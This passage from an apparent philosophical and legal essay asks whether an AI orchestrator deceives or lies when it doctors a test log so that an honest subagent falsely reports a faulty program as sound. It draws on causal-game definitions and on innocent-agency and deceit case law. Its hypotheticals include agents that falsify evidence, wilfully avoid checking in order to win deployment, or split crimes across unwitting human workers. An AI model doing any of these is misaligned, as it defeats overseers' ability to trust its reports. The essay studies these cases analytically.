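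Another orchestrator might leave out the same result because it looked irrelevant. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing whether the orchestrator would have included the failure if deployment had not depended on it. No orchestrator can pass on everything it has seen, so the right comparison is with an honest policy that passes on whatever would change the subagent's answer.

### The subagent that suspects and does not ask

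Suppose instead that the subagent notices something odd, such as timestamps out of order, and puts the chance of a fault at 0.3. It can ask for the original log, but asking lowers its utility by 0.2. If it gains 1 for a true report and nothing else, it should ask, because asking raises its expected utility from 0.7 to 0.8. If it also gains 0.5 from deployment, it does better not to ask, because writing "sound" straight away yields 1.2, while asking and then reporting truthfully yields 1.15. If deployment were guaranteed, asking would again be better, yielding 1.3 rather than 1.2. The subagent therefore avoids asking in order to secure deployment, which means it intends the person's decision to deploy.

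Yet under the causal-game definition this subagent does not deceive the person. It counts as believing that the program is sound because it would have reported the fault if it had seen it, since a true report is worth more to it than deployment. If its gain from deployment were raised to 2, it would write "sound" even after seeing the fault. It would then no longer count as believing that the program is sound, and it would deceive the person, even though it had seen the same odd log and written the same words as before.

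Awkwardly, the definition counts a subagent as a deceiver if it would have lied had it known the truth, but not if it deliberately avoided finding out. The problem is that the test for belief allows only yes or no, so it can't account for a suspicion of 0.3. One remedy is to apply the definition to a different proposition. A report that says "sound" without any caveat suggests that the subagent saw nothing odd, which the subagent knows is false. If the person would have ordered a second check on hearing about the timestamps, the subagent may have deceived them on that point.

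### Lying through someone else

The orchestrator that doctors the log deceives the person, but to lie it must also make a statement. It often does so by writing the final answer itself and saying that the program is sound. But it may instead forward the subagent's report word for word, or write that the subagent found no failures, which is true.

Philosophers call it proxy assertion when one party asserts something through another, as a politician does through a spokesperson. Ludwig's *Proxy Assertion* gives the example of a spokesman who denied, on President Nixon's behalf, that a certain decision had ever come before the president. The spokesman may well have thought this false, but if it was a lie, the liar was Nixon. A spokesperson needs to believe only that she is saying what her principal wants to assert.

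The orchestrator would be lying through the subagent if the subagent were its spokesperson, but the subagent in the release example does not fit that role. On Ludwig's account, the principal must authorise the spokesperson to speak in its name, and the audience must understand the arrangement and know who holds the role. The person waiting for the report may not know that the subagent exists. The orchestrator also asked the subagent for its own findings, which makes the subagent more like a witness. The orchestrator is then like someone who plants false evidence for an honest witness to find, and so deceives the court without telling it anything.

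The subagent would be a real proxy if the orchestrator instead told it to announce to customers, on the orchestrator's behalf, that the program is ready, and the customers knew whose message they were reading. The orchestrator would then be making the assertion through the subagent, and it would be lying if it knew of the fault. According to Ludwig, a spokesperson who chooses her own words commits her principal only to the gist. So if the subagent adds that four hundred tests passed, a figure nobody gave it, the orchestrator can disavow the figure but not the claim that the program is ready.

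Speech is easier to delegate than the belief and intention involved in a lie. In *The Epistemology of Groups*, Jennifer Lackey holds that a group can lie when no member lies, because a person or group can authorise someone else to speak for them, but not to believe for them. Hyska (2023), in *On Group Lies and Lying to Oneself*, adds that they cannot have someone else intend for them either. Hyska imagines a drug company's spokesperson who guesses at a press conference and says that a pill is safe even if its coating is crushed. The board knows from confidential tests that this is false, but does not know what the spokesperson is saying. The company has asserted something it does not believe, yet on many accounts of group intention it has not intended to mislead anyone.

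An orchestrator that falsifies a log does not raise this puzzle, because a single agent both knows about the fault and wants the false report. The puzzle arises again when the speaker is the whole system. It is most troubling in cases of fraudulent division, where someone who knows the truth deliberately keeps the part that speaks ignorant of it.

### Can an orchestrator assert anything?

This section has so far assumed that the orchestrator can make assertions. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that current language models cannot. They hold that an asserter must produce outputs whose function is to describe the world, and that those it deals with must be able to sanction it. Training a model for correctness may give its outputs the right function, but sanctions are the obstacle. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, explain that sanctions require others to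 keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker to be sensitive to this, and a loss of credibility to be bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings, which recalibrates itself after enough presses. The thermometer responds to complaints but is not harmed by them. Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that a chatbot has interests that a loss of credibility could damage.

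On this view the orchestrator cannot lie, even though it can deceive, because it cannot make assertions. Butlin and Viebahn do allow that people can use AI systems to generate proxy assertions, so the report might be an assertion by the company that runs the system. If so, the company has not lied either, because it does not know about the fault. Nobody has lied, then, even though the person has received a false assertion and been deliberately deceived.

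Even the company's role is doubtful. Philip Nickel, who first proposed the proxy view of machine speech, compared it to a father sending his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour and being responsible for what she says. Williams and Bayne object that most chatbot output has nobody in the father's position, since no human chose the words. The comparison works better where an organisation has endorsed a system's output in advance, as when a police department uses an AI system to issue traffic fines.

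Williams and Bayne also raise a dilemma for the proxy view, building on an argument by Butlin and Viebahn. Someone who reads out a script is only a conduit, while someone who interprets the principal's views makes her own assertions about what the principal believes, and others can hold her to them. The program that copies the log is a conduit at most. A subagent that reads the log and words its own report does more than a conduit, but calling it an interpreting proxy assumes it has the abilities in dispute.

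Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, also rejects the proxy view. An assertion creates a commitment to a particular listener, and Löhr argues that treating a chatbot as somebody's proxy does not supply anyone who bears that commitment. On this view, either chatbots do not speak at all, or our notion of responsibility has to broaden. Sparrow (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, similarly holds that testimony requires a speaker to stand behind their words. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) expresses doubt that AI systems can reflectively endorse anything.

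Cappelen and Dever take the opposite side in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024). They think theorists have modelled assertion too closely on human beings, and that a more abstract notion could fit machines. Many philosophers define assertion by a rule, such as "assert only what is true" or "assert only what you know", which leaves open what a machine would have to do to follow the rule. Williams and Bayne reply that Cappelen and Dever have not worked out the more abstract theory or shown that it improves on existing ones.

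They themselves argue that chatbots are proto-asserters, like a toddler who says "zoo!" when asked about her day. They cite Marks and Tegmark, who found patterns of internal activity in two language models that tracked whether a statement was true. When the researchers shifted the activity along those patterns, the models treated false statements as true. Such states are at least somewhat like beliefs. Green and Michel, who devised the police example, doubt that anything can be partly an assertion. Marsili argues that artificial utterances satisfy different conceptions of assertion to different degrees, so AI systems assert in one sense but not in another.

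The causal-game verdict is the same whichever side of this argument is right, because none of its conditions involves a statement. The argument still matters to a developer choosing rules, because a rule against lying might stop an orchestrator from writing a false final answer but would not stop it from withholding the single failing test from its subagent and then quoting the subagent accurately.

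## What does the law of innocent agency attribute to the person behind the act?

Criminal courts have long dealt with people who commit crimes through someone unaware of the crime. In 1840 an English court tried a woman named Michael, who wanted her baby to die. She gave the nurse who was boarding the baby a bottle of laudanum, an opium preparation, and told her it was medicine. The nurse thought the baby didn't need any and put the bottle away. Later the nurse's five-year-old son found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The court convicted Michael of murder, although she wasn't there and the nurse never gave the baby the drug.

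Lawyers call the boy an innocent agent. Australia's Attorney-General's Department explains in *11.3 Innocent agency*, a guide for practitioners, that the law attributes his act to the mother. Her intention and his act together make up the murder. The doctrine has three elements: a guilty mind in the person behind the act, conduct by someone else, and a causal link between the two, known as procuring.

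Procuring an offence differs from helping or encouraging it. A passenger who keeps giving a driver drinks he knows are alcoholic aids the offence of driving under the influence. If the passenger secretly adds the alcohol, the passenger procures the offence. Procuring requires no agreement between the two people, so it suits cases of trickery. An orchestrator that doctors a test log is like the passenger who secretly adds alcohol, and the subagent that honestly summarises the log is like the driver.

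Michael's case also shows that the act need not come from the person she had in mind. Suppose the orchestrator prepares the doctored log for one subagent, which ignores it, but another subagent finds it and reports that the program is sound. If the person then deploys the program, as the orchestrator intended, the orchestrator has still deceived them. It is doubtful that it has also deceived the second subagent under the causal-game definition, because it never intended that subagent to decide anything.

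### The Australian and American rules

Section 11.3 of Australia's Criminal Code codifies the doctrine. A person commits an offence if they have the required state of mind for each physical element and procure conduct by someone else that would have been an offence had the procurer engaged in it. The procurer's own conduct can also form part of the offence. In one of the department's examples, A posts a fraudulent order to a supplier and sends a dupe to collect the goods. A deceives the supplier and the dupe obtains the goods, which together make up the offence of obtaining by deception.

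Under section 2(b) of the U.S. Code's *Title 18*, anyone who wilfully causes an act is punishable as a principal if the act would be a federal offence when performed directly by "him or another". The Congressional Research Service's *Accomplices, Aiding and Abetting, and the Like* (2020) contrasts this with section 2(a), on aiding and abetting, which requires two guilty parties, a main offender and an accomplice. Section 2(b) requires only one guilty party and an innocent agent. Under both sections, somebody must have completed the offence.

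Neither rule requires proof that the intermediary was innocent. The Attorney-General's Department calls the doctrine's name misleading for this reason, and section 2(b) covers people who work through either a knowing or an unknowing intermediary. This helps in the release example, where an investigator might be able to prove that the orchestrator doctored the log but not whether the subagent noticed. The investigator can assess the orchestrator's responsibility without settling that question.

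### A false document and an honest witness

The closest case to deception through another person's honest statement is *United States v. Walser*, decided by the federal appeals court for the 11th Circuit in 1993. In 1989 a grand jury indicted Virginia Walser and her husband, who farmed in Alabama, for crop insurance fraud. It alleged that they had secretly sold about 4,980 bushels of insured soybeans under another name and then claimed for a poor harvest. The Walsers replied that those beans came from an uninsured crop on a different farm, and that Virginia Walser had told the insurer so at the time.

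To support this, she called Richmond Morrow, a claims specialist at the federal crop insurance agency, and had him bring documents from his own files. One was a form dated 14 July 1986 that described the uninsured crop. The jury acquitted the couple. An investigator then noticed a printer's name at the bottom of the form, and the printer told him it had not delivered any of those forms until 22 July. Walser had back-dated the form and sent it to Morrow, who filed it because he filed all his correspondence.

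A second grand jury indicted Walser for perjury. She argued that she could not have committed perjury because she had never been under oath in connection with the form. Morrow had been under oath, but he believed that the form was genuine. The court upheld her conviction, reasoning that section 2(b) combined Morrow's capacity to commit perjury as a sworn witness with Walser's intent that perjury be committed. Morrow was guilty of nothing, and he testified at the second trial that he felt tricked.

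Walser corresponds to the orchestrator, the form to the doctored log, Morrow to the honest subagent, and the first jury to the person deciding about the program, but the match is not perfect. Everything Morrow said in his own words may have been true, since he had received the form and kept it. The falsehood was in the document, and the perjury statute covers using a document that one knows contains a false declaration. Walser's case is therefore closer to one where a subagent quotes a doctored log than to one where it concludes for itself that the program is sound. The Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 1752 Subornation Perjury* cites the case for a similarly narrow rule about causing an innocent witness to introduce a false document. The prosecution also did not have to show that the first jury had believed the form, whereas the person in the release example has been deceived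 only if that person holds a false belief.

### Imputing an act without pooling minds

The court imputed Morrow's act and his status as a sworn witness to Walser. It did not impute her knowledge to him or treat them as one person. Combining what each of them knew and did would have created an imaginary witness who knew that the form was false and produced it anyway. That witness would be guilty of perjury, but the description would omit that Morrow was honest and that Walser had fooled him.

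Treating the orchestrator and its honest subagent as one agent has the same problem. The merged agent knows of the fault and reports that the program is sound, which correctly describes what happened to the person. But this description leaves out the orchestrator's deception of the subagent and makes a truthful summary look like part of a lie. Innocent agency supports the same verdict about the harm to the person while treating the two parties and their beliefs separately.

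An agent's knowledge is not attributed to the principal either. Under section 11.3, the procurer must personally have the required state of mind. If one subagent noticed the fault and the orchestrator innocently relied on another's clean test results, no one both knew of the fault and procured the false report, so no one is guilty under the doctrine. Civil courts face this kind of division between knowledge and conduct in claims for deceit, but they apply different rules.

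The parties can also be guilty of different things. In 1989 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, gave the example of a man who encourages a friend to trip someone up. The man knows that the victim has a bone condition and intends the fall to break the victim's leg, but the friend expects only a bruise. Under the Commission's draft criminal code, the man would be guilty of intentionally causing serious harm and the friend only of recklessly causing some harm. Similarly, an orchestrator might suggest that a subagent skip two tests that the orchestrator knows would fail, and the subagent might agree because it thinks they are trivial. The subagent would have misled the orchestrator's client about how thorough the testing was, perhaps deliberately, but only the orchestrator would have deceived the client about the fault.

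### Alldridge's objection from legality

Not everyone thinks the law needs the doctrine. Alldridge (1990), in *The Doctrine of Innocent Agency*, traces it to an old English rule that nobody could be an accessory unless someone else was guilty as the main offender. If a child or a dupe had performed the act, nobody else was guilty, so a court had to treat the person behind the act as the main offender or let them go. Alldridge argues that courts stretched the law to avoid letting that person go.

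- The state may punish people only for conduct that falls squarely within a defined offence.
- A criminal charge must therefore describe something that the defendant did.
- Some offences consist of performing a particular act, and someone who gets another person to perform it has not performed it.
- To convict that person as though they had performed it is to convict them on a false description.

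His main example is *Cogan and Leak*, an English case of 1976. Leak persuaded a drunken friend, Cogan, to have sex with Leak's wife. She did not consent, but Cogan had been led to believe that she did. Leak was convicted of aiding and abetting rape, and the court added that prosecutors could have charged him as the principal offender, with Cogan as his innocent agent. Alldridge finds that suggestion impossible to reconcile with the facts or the law of the time. Leak had not had intercourse with his wife on that occasion. Even if he had, it would not have been rape in law, because the law then presumed a wife's consent to sex with her husband while they lived together.

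Alldridge would still convict Leak, but he would separate the wrongful act from the guilt of the person who performed it. Cogan committed the act that the law of rape forbids, and his mistake excused only him. Leak could therefore be guilty as an accessory to that act, without anyone having to pretend that he had performed it.

The legal scholar Kadish regards the limits on innocent agency as "wholly technical". If a man deserves punishment for helping a guilty person commit a crime, Kadish sees no moral or policy reason to spare him when he causes an unwitting person to do the same thing. Alldridge replies that fair warning of what the law forbids is more than a technicality. That reply seems right for criminal law, where someone's liberty is at stake, but it gives no reason to doubt that Leak was morally responsible for what happened.

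Careful drafting can answer much of the objection. The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, a template for state criminal laws, makes a person "legally accountable" for conduct that they cause an innocent person to engage in. A charge in those terms truthfully alleges that the defendant caused the act. Alldridge accepts that such wording avoids false charges but thinks it unnecessary, because an ordinary rule about accessories could serve the same purpose.

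### The time of the guilty mind

Alldridge's other objection is that innocent agency may not meet the law's usual requirement that the guilty mind coincide with the guilty act. In Dickens's *Oliver Twist*, Fagin sends out boys, some of them too young to be criminally responsible, to steal handkerchiefs. When a boy takes one, Fagin may be asleep or thinking about something else. A court could look instead at what Fagin had in mind when he sent the boy out, but courts use that test to decide whether somebody is an accessory to another's crime. Alldridge concludes that Fagin procured thefts and handled stolen goods, and that saying he stole distorts language.

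The Model Penal Code requires the defendant to have a guilty mind when sending the innocent person out. The same rule works for an orchestrator, which may be doing nothing while its subagent writes the report. Its aim when it doctored the log is what matters. The causal game incorporates this rule by assigning intention to the policy the orchestrator follows, not to whatever it is computing when the report arrives.

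For many crimes neither objection arises. Murder consists of causing a death, by whatever means. Michael handed over the poison intending the baby to die, and the baby died of it. Her guilt follows from ordinary principles of causation, and the boy's act is one step in the chain, like a postal worker's delivery of a letter bomb. Alldridge therefore thinks the courts were right to convict the defendants in the early poisoning cases but did not need a special doctrine to do so.

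The difference between causing a result and performing an act also separates deceiving from lying. An orchestrator that deceives a person through an honest subagent has caused a result, so we can call it a deceiver without attributing the subagent's report to it. To call it a liar, we would have to treat the report as the orchestrator's own statement, which is the kind of attribution Alldridge distrusts.

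The appeal to causation also has limits. Kadish holds that a voluntary act by a person who knows all the relevant facts breaks the causal chain. If the subagent had found the fault independently and decided for its own reasons to report that the program was sound, the doctored log might have had no effect. The orchestrator would still have tried to deceive the person, but might have succeeded only by forwarding a report it knew to be false.

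### Offences that only some people can commit

Some statutes apply only to officials, bank employees or witnesses. The central question in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Ruffin* (1979) was whether an outsider can break such a law through an innocent insider. William Ruffin owned a condemned building in Brooklyn. His close friend Olga Defreitas directed a publicly funded programme for young mothers, and from 1970 to 1974 the programme paid him $115,000 to rent the building, which it never occupied. The statute punished fraud by people connected with an agency that received federal anti-poverty money, a description that fitted Defreitas but not Ruffin.

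The jury acquitted Defreitas and convicted Ruffin. The appeals court upheld his conviction by two votes to one. There was evidence that Ruffin had manipulated Defreitas and knew more than she did about the hopeless state of the building, so the jury could have found that she lacked criminal intent. The court relied on the words "or another", which Congress had added to section 2(b) in 1951. Ruffin could not have committed the offence directly, but another person, Defreitas, could. In the court's view, someone who causes an innocent intermediary to commit a criminal act adopts the intermediary's capacity as well as the act. Judge Wyatt, dissenting, agreed that Ruffin had committed "a big fraud" but did not believe this statute covered him.

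An Australian court applying section 11.3 should reach the opposite result. The section requires that the conduct would have been an offence if the procurer had engaged in it. The Attorney-General's Department gives the example of a private person who uses threats to make a public official abuse their office. The law can attribute the official's conduct to the person making the threats, but that person is not an official, so an essential element of the offence is missing. The department says this wording implicitly rejects the reasoning in *Cogan and Leak*.

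The implications of section 11.3 for someone in Walser's position are less obvious. If being under oath is part of the conduct, one can imagine Walser engaging in that conduct and committing perjury. If being under oath is a status, like being an official, she lacked it.

A developer who writes rules for AI agents can face the same problem. Suppose only a designated testing subagent may issue release certificates, and the rules forbid a tester from issuing a false one. An orchestrator that tricks the tester into issuing a false certificate is not a tester and has not issued the certificate itself. It has broken the rule under the reasoning in *Ruffin* but not under the Australian wording. The developer can avoid this dispute by forbidding all agents from causing a false certificate to be issued.

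### Who makes a statement?

American securities law has had a similar dispute over who makes a statement. The federal Rule 10b-5 forbids making an untrue statement of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), investors sued an investment adviser over misleading prospectuses issued by the fund it managed, which was a separate company. The Supreme Court held that the maker of a statement is whoever has ultimate authority over it, including its content and whether to communicate it, and that this was the fund. On this view, an adviser who helps write a statement does not make it, just as a speechwriter does not make the speech.

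Justice Breyer's dissent identified the gap that innocent agency fills. If dishonest managers feed falsehoods to an honest board, the board has no guilty mind and the managers have not made the statement. The majority left open whether another provision might cover people who act through innocent intermediaries. In *Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019), a banker emailed investors statements from his boss that he knew were false. He was not their maker, but the Court held that spreading them with intent to defraud fell under other parts of the same rule, which cover fraudulent schemes and practices.

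Under the standard in *Janus*, an orchestrator usually makes the system's final statement, even when it copies a subagent word for word, because it decides what reaches the person. If the subagent publishes its findings directly and has final control over them, the subagent makes the statement instead. A rule that covers only the makers of false statements would then miss an orchestrator that had doctored the evidence, but a rule against schemes to mislead would cover it.

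### When an AI system is the instrument

Suppose that a human manager falsifies the log and an AI subagent honestly summarises it for a customer. Section 11.3 covers the conduct of "another person", and an AI subagent is not a person in law, but this does not help the manager. If the offence consists of causing a result, the manager has caused it with a tool, just like someone who releases a poisonous snake near an enemy. The official notes on section 2(b) refer to an innocent "agent or instrumentality", which fits software regardless of what software knows.

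Offences that a person must commit by their own act remain difficult to attribute to the person behind the act. Alldridge cites a 1911 English decision that a man who sent his dog onto someone else's land had not entered it himself. For the same reason, he doubts that someone who sends a trained monkey or a robot into a house has committed burglary, which requires entry.

### When an AI system uses an unwitting person

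The law has more difficulty with the opposite arrangement, in which an AI agent directs unwitting people. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) considers AI agents that hire people through online labour platforms. One platform, RentAHuman, lets AI agents advertise physical errands, such as taking a photograph or attending a meeting. One advertisement in February 2026 was for someone to hand a cold Pepsi to a man named David outside a club in Barcelona. Krook worries that an agent could divide a crime into errands that each look harmless, so that none of the people it hires would know what they were contributing to.

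Those people would be innocent agents, so responsibility should pass to whoever procured their conduct with a guilty mind. But the procurer is an AI agent, which has no legal personality and no mind that a criminal court recognises. If the AI agent's user planned the crime, the user is guilty, and both the AI agent and the people it hired were instruments. But if the user only asked the AI agent to make a lot of money and it set up a pyramid scheme, Krook argues that the user and the developer lacked criminal intent, the AI agent cannot be guilty, and the hired workers may have known nothing. In that case, all the conduct of a crime has taken place, but possibly no one is guilty of it.

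Krook considers five scenarios with four parties in each, and finds clear criminal liability in only one of the twenty outcomes. The gap in liability is narrower than this count suggests, because five of the outcomes concern the AI agent itself, which cannot be liable in any scenario, and ten depend, by Krook's tally, on what a party knew or intended or on whether it was negligent. A user or developer who escapes criminal liability may still have to pay compensation for negligence, although Krook thinks it would often be hard to prove that they could have foreseen the harm.

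Hired workers can still be liable even if nobody told them the plan. Krook notes that someone who suspects a crime and deliberately avoids asking may have a guilty mind through wilful ignorance. The law is stricter here than the causal-game definition, under which the subagent that noticed odd timestamps and avoided asking about them did not deceive the person about the program.

The table applies these points to four versions of the release example. In each, somebody doctors the log, an honest intermediary reports that the program is sound, and a customer relies on the report. The table assumes that the false report would be a crime if a person had made it knowingly, and that whoever doctored the log did so to get the program deployed.

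| Who doctors the log | Who reports honestly | Who deceives the customer | Who could be criminally guilty |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| A manager | A human clerk | The manager | The manager |
| A manager | An AI subagent | The manager | The manager |
| An AI orchestrator, on a manager's instructions | A human clerk | The orchestrator and the manager | The manager |
| An AI orchestrator, without anyone's instructions | A human clerk | The orchestrator | Possibly nobody |

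In the last row, the doctrine is useful as a model of attribution, but it can't be applied as law because there is no defendant whom a court can convict. To use the model, an observer must establish who knew of the fault, who brought about the report and what the clerk believed. The causal-game tests define what those questions mean for an AI orchestrator without assuming that it has a mind in the legal sense. A developer can therefore be right to conclude that the orchestrator deceived the customer, and to retrain it, even though a prosecutor has nobody to charge.

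Krook rejects making AI agents themselves criminally liable, partly because a user could open a new session and have a fresh copy of the agent commit the same offence. He would instead create offences for users who knowingly bypass an AI system's safeguards, and strict liability for developers whose agents cause large-scale harm. Such laws would provide someone to hold responsible, but because strict liability requires no guilty mind, a developer's conviction would not show that the developer had deceived anyone.

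The causal-game definition and the law can also differ on a human principal. Under the definition, an orchestrator that shortens a log only to save space is not a deceiver. Alldridge argues that the person behind an innocent agent should need only the state of mind that the crime requires, which may be less than intention. A manager who shortened the log to save space, knowing that a clerk would then certify a faulty program, could be guilty of an offence for which knowledge is enough.

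## What follows when one part knows the truth and another part says something false?

The Court of Appeal's *Armstrong and Another v. Strain and Others* (1952) is still the leading English authority on what happens when one person knows the truth and another makes the false statement. In May 1949 a married couple agreed to buy a newly decorated bungalow for £2,400. An estate agent called Skinner had told them that he had seen it and that any building society would lend £1,200 on it. Cracks appeared soon after they moved in, because the bungalow was sinking, as it had four times before. The owner, Strain, knew this history, but Skinner did not. The couple sued them both for deceit, the civil wrong of causing loss by a dishonest statement.

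The couple first accused Skinner of lying. The trial judge, Patrick Devlin, found that his statement was false and perhaps rash, but honest. It would have been natural for Skinner to make more inquiries, but his failure to do so did not prove dishonesty. The couple also accused Strain of deliberately keeping the agents ignorant so that they would mislead a buyer. Devlin did not believe all of Strain's evidence, but he was not satisfied that Strain had committed fraud and acquitted him "with reservations". Strain had not authorised Skinner's statement and did not know he was making it.

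The couple's last argument was that Strain and Skinner had committed a fraud between them even if neither was dishonest, because Strain knew the facts, Skinner made the statement, and the law treats a principal and his agent as one. Devlin replied that there was "no way of combining an innocent principal and agent so as to produce dishonesty". In December 1951 three appeal judges agreed with him. The couple's lawyer wanted to keep open a claim for negligence, but an earlier decision prevented the court from considering one.

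### Fraudulent and innocent division

Before he became a judge, Devlin considered a hypothetical case in which a principal knows a statement would be false and an agent who does not know makes it. In his view, this division of the ingredients of fraud is fraudulent if the principal withheld the information hoping the agent would make the statement, but innocent if the principal merely failed to pass it on.

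*Ludgater v Love*, an English case of 1881, is an example of fraudulent division. Wharton reports in *A Commentary On The Law Of Contracts* that a farmer knew his sheep had a disease called the rot and hid this from his son. He sent the son to sell the sheep for the best price he could get, intending him to say that they were sound. The son told the buyer that they were all right. The court held the father liable because he himself intended to deceive the buyer, although the son was honest. The father used his son in the same way that the orchestrator with the doctored log uses its subagent.

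In *Cornfoot v Fowke* (1840), the owner of a house knew that there was a brothel next door. His agent did not, and told a prospective tenant that there was no objection to the house. The court held that this was not fraud because neither of them had meant to deceive anyone. *Agency-Fraud*, an American law journal's comment on the Armstrongs' case, points out that the judges would have decided otherwise if the owner had authorised the statement or had deliberately kept his agent from knowing about the brothel.

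In both cases the principal knew the relevant facts and an honest agent made a false statement. The cases differ in why the agent was ignorant, and the causal-game test for intention draws the same distinction. The farmer would have had no reason to hide the rot from his son if the buyer had been certain to pay full price for the sheep anyway. Nothing suggests that the owner of the house kept quiet for a similar reason.

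### The argument that principal and agent are one

The Armstrongs' lawyer took his argument from *Pearson v Dublin Corporation*, a 1907 House of Lords case. Lord Loreburn said in that case that it did not matter which of the principal and the agent had spoken and which had the guilty knowledge. In 1936 an appeal judge had read this to mean that a principal was liable for an agent's honest statement, even if the principal did not know that the agent was making it.

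There is a good case for that rule. If Strain had said the same thing to the Armstrongs himself, he would have been liable. He chose to sell through agents, and a buyer cannot tell which of the people on the seller's side knows what. A rule that requires the same person to both know the truth and make the false statement also gives sellers a reason to keep their agents badly informed. One edition of Pollock's textbook on civil wrongs called it inconvenient to excuse a principal who withheld information by oversight when one who withheld it on purpose would be liable.

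The Court of Appeal gave two main reasons for rejecting the argument. First, Lord Loreburn had spoken of "guilty knowledge" in a case where the claimants alleged that somebody had been fraudulent and that the falsehood had then passed through an innocent party. His remark therefore allows a court to hold one person liable for another's fraud, but not to find fraud where nobody committed any. Second, the House of Lords had ruled in *Derry v Peek* (1889) that a claim for deceit requires actual dishonesty. Lord Justice Romer reasoned that such a claim cannot succeed against people who are guiltless of fraud, and that the people in this case were guiltless.

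Both reasons depend on precedent, and the syllogism assumes that fraud must be found in an individual, which is what the couple disputed. Devlin's trial judgment in *Armstrong v Strain* contains a better explanation. In one sense, he said, a man knows a fact once someone has told him and he has "pigeon-holed it somewhere in his brain". In a narrower sense, he knows it only when he is fully conscious of it, and deceit requires this narrower kind of knowledge. Strain could have recited the bungalow's history if asked, but he could not have been conscious that it contradicted Skinner's statement, because he did not know Skinner had made it. The contradiction appears only when Strain's knowledge is combined with Skinner's words, and neither man had noticed it.

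Some American writers were more willing to combine the two. *Agency-Fraud* reports that the legal writer Tiffany thought the principal could be liable for fraud on the theory of a "composite mind", but that an extensive search found no American decision on the same facts.

### Adding up what a company knows

The case for combining minds is stronger when the defendant is a company, because a company knows only what the people in it know. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court upheld a bank's conviction for failing to report a customer's large cash withdrawals. The trial judge had told the jurors that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew, so if one employee knew about the withdrawals and another knew the reporting rule, the bank knew both. The appeals court reasoned that companies compartmentalize knowledge and should not escape their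 duties by doing so. But the offence was a failure to report, and the jurors still had to find separately that the bank had acted wilfully. The case therefore supports combining the facts that employees know, but not combining the minds of innocent employees to find the company dishonest.

American courts have been more reluctant to combine different people's knowledge in securities cases, where investors must prove scienter, meaning an intent to deceive or, in many courts, extreme recklessness. *Jury Returns Complete Defense Verdict for Exxon and Its Officers* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, describes a recent example. Investors sued the oil company Exxon and three former officers over statements in its 2015 annual report about reserves in Canada and the value of gas assets in the Rocky Mountains. The federal court in Texas told the jurors that Exxon could have the required state of mind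 only if "a single corporate official" had it, and that they could not construct it from the collective knowledge of officers and employees. The jury found for Exxon and the officers on every claim. Goodwin considers the instruction particularly important, but the jurors may have concluded that the statements were not false.

An English court reached a similar view in May 2026 in *Veranova Bidco LP v Johnson Matthey PLC & Ors* (Dias, 2026), a case about the sale of a business that made drug ingredients. The business's largest customer for one ingredient was paying $16 a gram when a rival offered to supply it for about $8. The customer's contract allowed it to switch suppliers unless the business matched the offer or the two sides agreed on another arrangement. The sellers nevertheless gave a warranty, a contractual promise, that the business was not renegotiating any key contract to its detriment.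 The judge found the warranty false, but the sale contract required the buyer to prove fraud or wilful misconduct to succeed, and the buyer alleged only fraud.

The sellers' chief executive knew about the offer and what it meant for the business. He did not work on the warranties, which lawyers had prepared with information from the managers of the business. The buyer argued that the sellers had committed fraud if they gave a false warranty while one of their executives knew the facts that made it false. The judge, Dias, rejected this argument. For fraud, at least one executive had to know the facts, know enough about the warranty to see that they were relevant, and either know that the warranty was false or be reckless about whether it was. An executive who didn't care what the company was promising could also be reckless. Dias found that none of the four executives had been fraudulent,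 and warned that the buyer's approach would erode the distinction between fraud, negligence and innocence.

The point is not finally settled. Macfarlanes' *Corporate dishonesty* notes that the judge accepted there was no clear authority and gave permission to appeal. The law firm suggests that an appeal court might treat recklessness as partly objective, so that what one officer knew would help to show whether another had been reckless. Lord Justice Singleton said in the Armstrongs' case that if an officer writes something untrue when many colleagues know the truth, a court may infer that the officer did not believe it or did not care. But that is evidence about the officer's own mind, and an officer who really believed the statement can answer it.

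People can also agree to combine what they know. In *Synthos v Ineos*, another English case of 2026, the sale contract treated the knowledge of certain named people as the company's own. The seller had promised that, as far as it was aware, no legal proceedings were likely. The judge thought he could add together what the named people knew to decide whether the promise was false, although his decision did not depend on this.

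The two lines of authority conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different things. A duty to report, or a promise about what a company knows, concerns information, which can sensibly be combined across the company's parts. An accusation of deceit concerns what somebody was trying to do with the information. A customer could therefore require the supplier of an AI system to promise that no part of the system holds a record of a failed test. If the supplier overlooked a log containing such a record, it would break the promise, but that would not by itself mean anyone had deceived the customer.

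### Dividing the knowledge in the release example

In the release example, the orchestrator and its subagent can know different things, much as Strain and Skinner did. Suppose the orchestrator has run a long test overnight, and the log records a fault. It has asked a subagent to write a status report that goes straight to the person, and it does not see the report. The subagent runs some short tests, which never reach the faulty part. It writes in good faith that the program is sound, and the person deploys the program.

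As before, nine programs in ten are sound. The orchestrator gains 1 for keeping its delegation message short, the subagent gains 1 for a true report, and neither gains anything from deployment. The orchestrator therefore gets 1 if it leaves out the log and 0 if it attaches it. These figures would be the same if the person were certain to deploy the program anyway, so the orchestrator does not intend the deployment. The orchestrator meets the other conditions, because the person has a false belief that it does not share.

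The orchestrator acts the same way whatever it has seen, and it meets the condition about its own belief only in that sense, as the signaller in the war game did. It has the log the way Devlin's man has a pigeon-holed fact, and could produce the log if someone asked.

The subagent does not meet the condition about its own belief, because it would have reported the fault if it had seen it. It also has no interest in the person's decision.

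A stake in deployment could change the verdict on the orchestrator. If it expects the subagent to vouch for the program and gains anything from deployment, it intends the deployment, for the same reason as the orchestrator that shortens a log, and the division is fraudulent. If it does not know that the status report will say anything about whether the program is sound, it does not intend the deployment, even if it would welcome it, because as far as it knows, leaving out the log has no effect on what the person does.

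### What the merged agent has forgotten

Suppose an analyst merges the orchestrator and the subagent into one agent that has the log, writes the report and receives both payoffs. Merging them does not create an arrow from the log to the report. The merged agent makes two decisions, one about the delegation message and one about the report, and it sees the log only when making the first. It sounds like a liar only because the merged description says that one agent had evidence of the fault and told the person that the program was sound.

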